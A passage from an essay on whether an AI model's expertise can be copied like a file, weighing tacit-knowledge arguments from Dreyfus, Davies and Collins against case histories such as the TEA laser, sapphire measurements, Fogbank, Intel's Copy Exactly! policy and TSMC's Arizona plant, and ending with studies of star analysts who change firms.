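That counts against Dreyfus's claim about machine learning, at least in work that needs no body, and supports the copying argument, because an expert judgement that no one ever stated is now stored in a file. The implications for the bank's engineer are less clear, because no checker can score a million attempts at her job overnight. Her judgement rests on a handful of failures over twenty years and on decisions whose results took months to appear.

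### Whether networks hold tacit knowledge at all

Philosophers have also disputed whether "tacit knowledge" is the right name for what a network has. The term is awkward even for people because, as *Tacit knowledge* points out, what it describes must be both tacit and knowledge. If we stress that nobody can put it into words, we may wonder whether there is anything to know, but specifying what the person knows makes it explicit.

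In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for tacit knowledge that looks at what causes a system's behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that Davies wanted tacit knowledge of a rule to require more than behaviour that fits the rule, but less than having the rule stored in a database. A network that sorts cats from dogs might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers alone might not show which rule, if either, describes how it works.

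Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity requires answers that share a pattern of meaning to share a cause. One internal mechanism should lie behind every answer about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail, even if it gave all the same answers.
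- Syntactic structure, which here has nothing to do with grammar, requires inputs with the same meaning to share some internal property that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies denied that networks of the relevant kind meet the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" changes with context, so it is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Because the two patterns have no shared property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes both, so the networks also lack causal systematicity.

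Budding thinks Davies asked for too much. A language model has an embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that similar patterns can do the job Davies gave to identical ones. Her evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as it would if the sentences shared a mechanism. If the model had memorised its sentences one by one, the edit should have changed only the targeted sentence.

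She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread and some spilled over into other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where the model stores a fact. The model, GPT-J, is also an early one.

Another problem with using the experiment against the acquisition objection is that it tested explicit knowledge, the location of the Eiffel Tower, which appears in countless texts. Meng's result suggests that a model can hold a stated fact in a form that nobody can simply read off its weights. It doesn't show that a model has learned what a radiologist sees in an X-ray and can't describe. To show that, someone would have to find the mechanism behind such a judgement, alter it, and see the model's answers change across many different images.

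If Davies turned out to be right about today's models, their copies would still be exact, but there would be less reason to call the original an expert. A model that has memorised its answers one at a time should do badly on cases unlike any it has seen, and a million copies of it would do badly on the same cases. An employer is therefore likely to learn more by testing models on unfamiliar cases than by asking whether they have tacit knowledge.

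## Arguments that part of expertise lies in bodies, groups and places

A model could pass every test on unfamiliar cases and still be of little use to the bank on its first morning there. Suppose the bank could duplicate its senior engineer, body and all, and lend the duplicate to a bank in another country. The duplicate would have all of the engineer's knowledge and skills, but she would be unfamiliar with the new bank's systems and a stranger to its staff.

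That is the mild version of the location objection, and it is hard to deny. The British sociologist Harry Collins has defended a stronger version for decades. He thinks that a group decides what counts as doing a job well, mostly in conversation, and that its standards keep changing. In his view, an expert is someone who takes part in that group. If he is right, even a perfect copy will gradually stop being an expert if it stops taking part.

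### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or, as Collins points out in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, an expert may not realise what the other person needs to know and so never mention it. Collins (2001) adds that a visitor can pick up a habit from a colleague without either noticing that anything important has passed between them. Scientists trying to build a new kind of laser in the 1970s depended heavily on knowledge like this.

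The reason for the bank's two-hour delay is knowledge of this kind. If the first model learned it in training, its copies will have it too, and otherwise someone can give them a written note. There will always be more knowledge of this kind, though, because people keep finding things that work before they can explain why.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the skill of Polanyi's cyclist, depends on the human body and brain. Collins doesn't find it mysterious. He thinks the cyclist has trouble using the formula for balance mainly because she can't calculate fast enough. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, she might be able to ride by following the formula. Copying a robot's control software can transfer this kind of skill to a second robot with the same build, though the software would need some retraining for a robot with longer arms. But the owner must also pay for the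 second robot. Premise 3 of the copying argument is therefore false for physical work, because a thousand AI plumbers need a thousand bodies as well as the computing power to run them.

Collins himself gives a reason to think that many jobs depend less on having a body than Dreyfus supposed. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) argues that people can learn to make sound practical judgements about work they have never done, just by talking at length with the people who do it. He calls this interactional expertise. Technical managers rely on it. Gary Sanders, for example, ran the construction of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, and then moved to a giant telescope project. Collins never worked as a physicist, but after decades among gravitational-wave researchers he passed as one of them in a question-and-answer test. In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, Collins, Clark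 and Shrager (2008) mention that colour-blind people could similarly pass as having normal colour vision when they talked about colour.

Dreyfus never accepted this. He thought that nobody could understand a practice without being able to perform it, and he and Collins argued about it from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. Both agreed that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. The argument from the body therefore applies much more strongly to the work of surgeons and plumbers than to that of payment engineers. Collins accepts, however, that the language of tennis exists because some people play tennis, and that a group that only talked could never have developed it. If copies replaced the people in a trade who only talk about the physical work, they would still depend on someone continuing to do that work and reporting what happened.

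Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people keep it current by living there. Collins's main example is driving in traffic. Changing gear is much the same everywhere, but dealing with other drivers differs between countries. On a visit to China in 2005, he sat in a car whose driver left an elevated highway by crossing to the wrong side and going down the entry ramp. Oncoming vehicles parted to let the car through, and the other passengers found this normal. Italians also expect other drivers to cope with surprises, but Chinese habits would cause accidents in Italy. Collins thinks no written description could capture the right balance in either country. He added that driving in China might have changed since his visit, which would fit the view that people need to live in a society to keep such knowledge current.

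Collins claims only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but machines can now do some of the things he gave as examples. In 2010 he wrote that nobody could imagine how to build a machine with the social judgement of a good typist, who decides which mistakes in a draft to correct and how much care the job deserves. Language models now do this routinely, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. Models have evidently learned a good deal of collective knowledge, and copying their weights copies all of that knowledge.

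In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) call the success of language models a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because a network that learns from a society's writing comes much closer to being part of that society than a rule-based program does. They think the remaining gap is in what the society hasn't written down yet.

### Moving the contents of one brain into another

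Collins (1995) had approached copying more directly in *Humans, machines, and the structure of knowledge*, which considers what would happen if someone could transfer the contents of one person's brain into another's. Symbolic knowledge, such as a list of facts, would transfer easily. Other knowledge would transfer only if the receiver had the right body. A tennis champion's reflexes would be of little use to someone with short arms and a weak shoulder. Some abilities depend on how the brain is built, so the receiving brain would have to match. And some knowledge belongs to the surrounding society, so it would work only while the receiver stayed in contact with that society.

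Expertise is easier to copy between computers running an AI model than between the people in this thought experiment. The second computer runs the same network as the first, so the receiving "brain" always matches, and the body hardly matters for desk work. Society is the only serious obstacle left.

Collins tries to isolate that obstacle with a scene from *Star Trek*. A doctor shows the android Data the steps of a dance once, and he repeats them perfectly at full speed. She then tells him to improvise a little on the ballroom floor, and he does that perfectly too. Collins accepts that Data could repeat the steps, but not that he could improvise so well. Whether a new step looks stylish or ridiculous depends on the fashion, the partner and the room, and a fast brain isn't enough to judge that.

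He also considers a room containing a written answer to every possible question. If a question and its answer can each have 100 characters, and a keyboard offers about 100 characters to choose from, the number of possible pairs is:

100^200 = 10^400

Nobody could write out such a list, since it would have far more entries than the universe has particles. But Collins argues that even with the list, someone in the room who only looked up answers would not be as good as a fluent speaker. He reasons that the list would capture a "frozen moment" of a language that keeps changing, and that a sensible answer depends on what else is going on at the time.

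A file of weights also stops changing once training ends, which gives it one advantage over human tradition. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* quotes Polanyi's claim that an art nobody practises for a generation is "altogether lost". A model that learned to drive in Beijing in 2005 would still have exactly the same skill thirty years later, though it would no longer drive safely there.

Unlike the list of answers, a model can respond to what is in its context, so a copy that reads this morning's messages isn't cut off from recent events as Collins's room is. It is less clear how well reading substitutes for taking part, and this probably varies. A copy could learn about a new rule on payment deadlines from a message, but a slow shift in how much risk the bank's managers will tolerate may never appear in one.

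Collins takes his most radical position in his exchange with the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Jeff Shrager. He writes that if we drew the network of connections that makes language possible, it would run through everyone who speaks, and the skull would be "at best, an inconsequential dotted line". Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins regards individuals as parasites on what their society knows. On this view, copying an expert would leave out the connections to other people that the expert's knowledge depends on.

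A natural reply is that the bank can give a copy the engineer's mailbox, phone line and place in meetings. This works well for one copy but badly for a thousand, because the people the copies would deal with have limited time. The partner bank's night manager can know one engineer, or perhaps five, well enough to trust them at 3 a.m., and the number of night managers doesn't grow with the number of copies.

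### Learning by taking part

*Situated Learning* (1991), by Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, compares several kinds of apprenticeship and concludes that newcomers learn by doing small but real parts of the work where they can watch the rest. Tailors' apprentices in Liberia started with finishing touches such as buttons and hems, then learned to sew, and only later to cut the cloth. By then they had handled many complete garments and knew what the cutting was for. Apprentice butchers in an American supermarket did much worse, because their employer had them wrap meat in a room where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting it.

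Copies of an AI model that each get a single subtask work under the same conditions as the butchers. But the employer created those conditions and can change them by showing the copies more of the work.

The philosopher Barry Smith draws a much stronger conclusion in *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024). He argues that scientific skill can pass only through personal contact between master and pupil, and that AI models will therefore fail at the parts of science that matter. The theorem-proving systems that Chuma and colleagues describe had no such apprenticeship, so a machine can evidently acquire this kind of skill without personal contact.

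For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman filmed people at Xerox using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each job but too little access to what was going on around it. It followed users' progress through a few events it could detect, such as someone opening a cover or pressing a button, and couldn't hear them say they were lost. When a mistake looked like a correct step, it carried on with the next instruction. Suchman argued that people treat a plan as one resource among many, and that what they do depends on circumstances no plan can list in advance.

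Better sensors solve much of this problem. A model that can see the user's screen and hear the conversation has most of the information the photocopier lacked. But someone still has to place the model in each room or connect it.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that some useful knowledge exists only in a particular place for a short time. His examples include a shipper who earns his living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows which houses are about to come up for sale. A central planner could never collect all this knowledge, because the details would get lost in the statistics or go out of date before they arrived. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

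Hayek's argument is stronger against a single AI planner than against many copies of a model. If copies are cheap, a shipping company can put one in every port, where it can read the ledgers and take the calls. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to gather such local knowledge centrally. But the shipper in Hayek's example makes money because his rivals don't know about a half-empty steamer, so he has a strong reason not to tell a model whose other copies work for them. The model's owner can promise to keep each customer's information separate, but then the copies no longer learn from one another, and each office has to teach its own copy.

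### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

Location may matter even in science, where researchers publish what they find. Collins and Thorne argue that the published record leaves out the judgements that matter most at the research frontier. Their main example comes from Collins's years among gravitational-wave physicists, whose detectors bounce lasers through long tubes with the air pumped out. He sent a few of them a paper by a university physics professor arguing that the detectors could not work as well as they believed. One praised the writing, equations and figures, and said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of them intended to read it properly.

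Collins asked why, and combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field into eight reasons:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article, or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
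7. The journal and the paper kept drawing on and citing the same small circle of people.
8. It was a typical crank attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped taking those seriously.

Collins gave the first reason and the physicists gave the rest. Collins and Thorne argue that almost all of this knowledge is tacit, and that physicists acquire it by talking within small groups that trust one another. Models don't have it because they learn from text and "they are not invited into the forums in which these discussions take place".

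A copy with access to a citation database could check several of these reasons by looking up the author's record, seeing who cites the journal, and counting how often the leading groups mention him. The reasons that begin "never heard of" rely on a physicist's ignorance, which is informative because her colleagues would have mentioned the author if he mattered. A model that has read nearly everything may well have heard of him and his journal, so it has to use citations to work out whether he matters.

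Collins and Thorne reply that physicists wouldn't be happy with a statistical substitute, since it would also reject every truly new idea. They point out that the physicists did consider an implausible claim by Joseph Weber, an established researcher, about the sensitivity of his own detectors. That is a fair point about crude citation counts. But the physicists were also using a shortcut and knew it, as one of them mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

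The larger weakness is that Collins and Thorne report no trial in which a model was given the fringe paper to assess. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no. Collins and Thorne attribute these answers to the state of the literature or to corrections by developers, so they expect models to do well once scientists have settled a question in print. A trial with the fringe paper could have shown whether models do badly before then.

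They also see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute at the frontier of fields they call hypernormal, such as molecular biology. Researchers in these fields agree so completely about methods that a student has learned them all by the end of a doctorate. Progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, and only time and resources limit it. This is a large concession to the copying argument, because work with only those limits is the work that a million copies would speed up most.

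They also say that any field in which computers produce new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If they applied the label only after an AI had succeeded, no result could disprove this claim. But their criterion, agreement about methods, can be checked independently. Mathematics arguably meets it, since mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, though they disagree much more about which problems are worth solving.

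### A new puzzle for people and models

Collins and Thorne's experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. One of three boxes contains a car and the others contain goats. A contestant chooses a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the contestant's chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because the models had absorbed people's discussions of Fraser's example or developers had inserted the answer, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

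To test this, they needed a version of the puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game. All 20 advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. The people they asked did consider this, after having the original puzzle explained to them. Several worked out that the contestant should keep the first box, which gives a 2/3 chance of a goat. One chose the box that the host had already opened, which was certain to contain a goat.

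The gap is striking, although the method slightly favours the humans. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne discarded four answers: a bare "yes", an unexplained "no" and two that disputed the standard solution. If all four count as failures, 10 of 14 people succeeded, compared with 0 of 20 models. Many of the models were also closely related and came from the same few companies, so they were not really 20 independent attempts.

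It is much less clear that the result has anything to do with where knowledge is located. People outside any closed group of experts know that goats give milk and that cars need petrol, and models' training data includes plenty about both. The models failed to treat these facts as relevant, probably because the puzzle looked so much like the famous one. Every copy of a model would share this flaw, but better training could remove it without any contact with survivors.

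Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve this puzzle within a year or two of its publication, once people have discussed it. If that happens, either the discussion or a general improvement in models could explain it. Only a steady supply of new puzzles could distinguish between the two explanations. Collins had already tried one in which the doors were ordinary but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they don't know how.

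### What a new copy would still need

Collins and Thorne accept that the technology could soon let a model join a community such as the gravitational-wave physicists and learn from its conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as he does. They also worry about models learning from speech without the boundaries that scientists maintain around expert groups. But if one model served such an apprenticeship and the training went into its weights, its owner would have to pay for it only once.

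The claim that copies lose skill is therefore very different from the claim that each copy has to be equipped and introduced before it is useful. The first would undermine the copying argument everywhere, while the second adds preparation that human experts need too. An engineer who changes banks also leaves her local knowledge behind, and people who change employers often do worse at first, so a new copy should be compared with a new recruit.

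How much the introduction costs depends on where the copies go. Let L be the hours it takes to learn one workplace, p the number of workplaces, n the number of copies, and c the hours needed to set up each copy once its workplace has good notes. Then:

hours per copy = (L × p) ÷ n + c

Suppose learning a workplace takes 1,000 hours (L), and each copy needs another 10 hours of its own (c). If 500 copies join one bank and share what the first of them learned, each needs an average of 12 hours. If they go to 500 different banks, each needs 1,010 hours, which is not much better than hiring people. The calculation assumes that notes can hold what the first copy learned, and they will miss some of it. But it suggests that the location objection matters least when an owner puts many copies to work in one place, such as an AI company using them for its own research.

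Unrecorded talk is one of the things that are hard to give a copy however much a firm spends, although less talk goes unrecorded than it used to. Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and texts between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and a firm can give a copy access to its archive of those. It can also record meetings, but people are then likely to be more careful about what they say, and remarks such as "don't trust that group's numbers" would probably disappear first.

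Expertise also depends on standing among colleagues. They leave the redundant check in place because the engineer has been right before. A copy can't inherit her reputation, but it may have its own. If the same model has done well at forty banks, the forty-first has some reason to trust it from the start, more than it would have with most new recruits. But a serious mistake by one copy is evidence about all of them, so every copy could lose its standing at once after a single failure.

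The same difficulty has appeared in mathematics, where AI has been most successful. Chuma and colleagues report Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions often come from people who prompted a model and can't answer questions about the result or give a talk on it. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers join the field. The proof may be correct, but mathematicians usually learn what a proof is good for by questioning the person who found it. The model could probably answer many of their questions if they could put them to it during the seminar.

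## Case histories of techniques that proved hard to copy

In the early 1970s Harry Collins interviewed physicists around Britain who were trying to build the same laser. They had articles describing it, but nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone. Case histories like this are vivid evidence that expertise can fail to pass from one group to another. But companies have also reproduced skills that their own engineers couldn't fully explain.

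### The TEA laser

The TEA laser was a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, about twice the pressure at which earlier ones had worked. The hard part was sending an even electrical discharge through the gas without the discharge collapsing into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968, but it was officially secret until the laboratory announced it in 1970. The device was fairly small and cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

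Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building a TEA laser reached seven British laboratories. Every one that succeeded had help from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff. Visitors often had to go back or phone after their first attempt failed.

Some of what they lacked was kept secret. One of the Canadians said that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for a reader to do it too. Rival university groups would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. A more generous author or host could have solved this part of the problem.

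Experts' willingness to share didn't help when they didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a circuit diagram that shows a large capacitor joined to the laser's top electrode. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the lead would then be too long and the laser wouldn't work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

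Experts also insisted on details that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to machine electrodes to that standard and found it impossible. Meanwhile, a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

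Physicists twice tried to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. A model that has read the whole literature but built nothing is in much the same position as these middlemen. This supports the acquisition objection, at least for new experimental techniques.

Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't find out why, and they gave up. They could copy only the features they noticed, and they might have missed a small difference such as a slightly longer lead. Copying a model doesn't depend on noticing its features, because a computer can check that two files of weights are identical, so the group's failure isn't good evidence against the copying argument.

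Collins admits that his case is untypical. The field was new, so physicists hadn't learned the relevant skills in training, and he chose an experimental technique because the missing knowledge would be easier to see. The written sources also improved when a later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from that article, but first phoned its authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material as a result.

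After failing to build a laser itself, one British laboratory found it quicker to buy one from a Canadian company. Its physicists could then use the device without learning how to build it.

### Sapphire and the right amount of grease

Collins found a similar case 25 years later among the gravitational-wave physicists. They wanted mirrors made of a material that keeps ringing for a long time after being struck, because such a material adds less noise to the detector. Physicists measure this with a number called the quality factor, or Q. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second, the time the vibration takes to fall to half its size is:

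t = (Q × ln 2) ÷ (π × f)

A group at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years, but nobody elsewhere had got above 50 million. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the amplitude of the vibration takes 37 minutes to halve if the quality factor is 400 million, and less than five minutes if it is 50 million.

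To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration fades. Energy can leak away through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, so a clumsy experimenter almost always gets a value that is too low.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team at Glasgow University closed the gap. In the summer of 1998 the team spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the team tried 20 ways of hanging it before he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. The team carried on because they had watched him work and trusted him. Checkhov came back in June 1999, and after another week,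 much of it spent in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million.

The Glasgow team had been missing several parts of Checkhov's technique. He hung his crystals on very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in time with the crystals and drain their energy. The Russians' book included a diagram of a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. Checkhov also used fine Chinese silk, while Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and he saved time by using a poorer vacuum until the final runs.

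The book said that the thread needed grease, such as pork fat, but not how much, and there are no good words for the right amount. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow team tried running it across the skin behind the ear and found that only some people had suitable grease, and their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

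Most of this would fit in a page of notes, once someone knew what to include. The team leader thought the most important lesson was patience. His group used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, while Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result first took them and how many it still takes, so that others know when to keep trying.

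In a brief report in July 1999, an Australian group said it had repeated the Russian result independently, with a tungsten wire, so working side by side wasn't the only way to achieve it. The visits to and from Glasgow probably saved time on a technique that a determined group could have rediscovered.

Visits take up a lot of the expert's time, though. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that development stopped for a year because so many people wanted him to explain the laser. If his knowledge had been in a model, its owner could have sent a copy to everyone who asked and kept the original working on development, although the copies would have needed someone to handle the equipment.

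### Skills that lapse

A skill that passes only from person to person can disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this idea to question the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that textbook physics will survive, but that designers also rely on judgement they have never written down. If those designers retired without training successors, anyone who started again would face "reinvention rather than simply copying".

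The evidence for the tacit-knowledge objection is mostly historical. Mackenzie and Spinardi explain in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of an American design in 1945. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and gave the work top priority, yet copying the design took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

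The four years the work took are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a new industry in a country wrecked by war. But they show that a stolen description was not enough to make the work quick.

Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, is a closer test because the United States had to repeat its own work. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. From 2000 it needed more Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. According to *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left.

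The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew this was a risk. It planned early trials in an existing small pilot plant and two years of practice in a new plant. But the new plant opened a year late, and the trials paused when their funding went to other work. In 2000 the agency had also considered an easier substitute but rejected it, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In 2007 it found problems with its final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

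Poor management, as well as lost know-how, explains much of the programme's delay. GAO points out that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the programme was delayed. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank but conceded that losing experienced staff had made the job harder. By then it was making Fogbank that it described as at least as good as the original.

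Later in 2009, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, reported that the original makers had unknowingly depended on a quirk of their old process, which the modern process had removed. Better records or help from the retired staff might not have solved the problem, since the staff had never known that the quirk mattered. The surest protection would have been to keep the old process running unchanged.

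Los Alamos National Laboratory now has an AI tool that searches more than two million documents, most of them written by people who have since left. The tool can find only what someone wrote down. The laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) also stresses mentoring, for lessons "that can't be found in manuals or databases".

How an employer organises people also affects whether they pass on what they know. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, disputes the belief that knowledge about biological weapons moves easily. She compared the former American and Soviet state programmes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of her later book, she found that American scientists could discuss problems with colleagues inside and outside their institutions. Soviet secrecy mostly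 kept institutes apart, and some scientists there invented results to avoid punishment. Changes of mission and staff also affected how well such programmes worked.

These findings support the location objection, and copies of a model kept in separate, secret projects would face the same barrier.

### Copying a whole factory

Chip makers have had a similar problem, with much more money at stake. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers can't always say which details affect the yield, the share of chips that work. In the 1980s Intel developed a process in one factory and then passed it to others, where engineers chose some of their own equipment and made their own improvements. Yields usually fell and could take a long time to recover.

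Intel set up new factories under a policy called Copy Exactly!, which Chris McDonald, one of its engineers, described in the company's *Technology Journal* in 1998. Engineers had to reproduce everything from the original factory that might affect the manufacturing process, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. They matched the machines and their settings, the pipes and, by some accounts, even the paint. They compared measurements from the two factories at each stage. If the measurements differed, they looked for something they had failed to copy instead of just adjusting the new machine to compensate. Intel introduced later improvements at all the factories together.

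McDonald reported that new factories started with yields close to the original's. This is Intel's own account, and other things the company learned about making chips in those years may also have helped. But the policy makes sense if nobody knows which details matter. The physicists with the failed laser would have benefited from a second laboratory identical to the first, including the position of the capacitor.

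The management scholars Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski set out a theory of this in *Replication as Strategy* (2001), using chains such as McDonald's as their model. A company that wants to open a thousand similar branches would ideally know which features make a branch succeed, which of them it can reproduce, and where they are worth reproducing. Winter and Szulanski call this knowledge the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. No company has all of it at the start. A company must first experiment until one branch works, and it learns more as it opens others.

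In the meantime, the company can use the successful branch as a template. Staff copy it closely, including features that may be pointless. When the new branch has trouble, they go back to the original, where they can find answers to questions nobody thought to ask beforehand. The Fogbank engineers had no such template, because the government had dismantled the full-scale plant.

A new branch that copies the template closely also copies its mistakes, and its staff have to put off changes that would suit local customers. Winter and Szulanski think that adapting too early is often worse, because staff may remove something important without realising it.

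The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC has tried to reproduce its methods in Arizona, where it announced a factory in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, delayed this to 2025, saying that too few workers had the skills to install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and brought hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training that could last more than a year. In 2024 about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

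Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that the share of usable chips, or yield, in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. In January 2025 the chief executive, C. C. Wei, said more cautiously that the factory had begun volume production with yields comparable to Taiwan's. Both claims come from the company, and they concern a process it had already run for years in Taiwan.

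TSMC's experience is evidence for both sides. The machines and instructions were evidently not enough without people who knew how to use them, as the location objection would predict. Once TSMC had moved the people too, the factory seems to have worked about as well as the originals. But TSMC couldn't duplicate its engineers, so each one it sent to Arizona was unavailable in Taiwan.

### A paper or a factory

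Case histories can show that a gap existed and what seems to have closed it, but not how common such gaps are. Collins studied the TEA laser because it suited his argument, and Fogbank became famous because it went wrong. Laboratories also learn techniques from papers without trouble, but sociologists have little reason to write about those cases. Measuring how often written instructions fail would take a representative sample of cases or an experiment, such as the laboratory trial of novices described two sections later.

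These cases help clarify what kind of copying AI involves. A British physicist reading an article about the TEA laser had to rebuild a skill from a description of its results. The owner of an AI model copies the working model itself, including its quirks, so making an exact copy is much more like duplicating a factory than reproducing a technique from a paper.

A copy of an AI model is better than any copy Intel or TSMC could make of a chip factory. The weights contain the counterpart of the engineers' skills as well as the machines' settings, so the owner doesn't have to send staff with the copy, as TSMC did when it staffed half of a new factory from Taiwan.

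But a model also needs software and chips to run it, and these can go wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. The faults were in how its servers handled requests and produced text, and some affected only certain kinds of hardware, so identical weights did not guarantee identical performance. Anthropic could fix the faults once it had found them, so this is a much smaller problem than training a new generation of physicists.

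The factory comparison is weaker when a copy goes to a new workplace. The copy is then more like TSMC's machines arriving in Arizona without the technicians.

A new version of a model isn't an exact copy either. When a company trains a successor on different data, the new model may lose a useful behavior that nobody had noticed in the old one, much as the modern Fogbank process lost a quirk of the original. The company can at least keep the old weights, give both models the same tasks and look for differences, an option the Fogbank engineers didn't have.

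Someone would still first have to teach a model a craft like the sapphire measurement. A model trained only on the Russians' book would learn about the pork fat, but not how much to use. It might learn the amount from a few weeks in Glasgow with a camera and a patient experimenter.

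## Statistical studies of experts who move and firms that spread their methods

Case histories such as Fogbank's show that expertise can be lost between one place and another, but not how much is usually lost. Researchers have tried to measure this by following large numbers of skilled people who changed employer, divided their time between workplaces or lost a close colleague. An expert who does equally well everywhere must carry her skill with her, and a model with the same skill would carry it in its weights. If she does worse after a move, part of what made her good probably depended on her old workplace.

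### What experts lose in a new workplace

Groysberg (2011) writes in *Transferable skills?* that many people believe a star at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley and carry on "without missing a beat". He and his colleagues had tested this belief on securities analysts, who study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. Analysts seem to need little beyond their own judgement and company reports, so their performance should carry over to a new firm.

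Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star analysts' performance often fell as soon as they changed employer and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved to a weaker firm or without their colleagues. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, and those who moved to a better firm or took teammates with them showed no significant decline.

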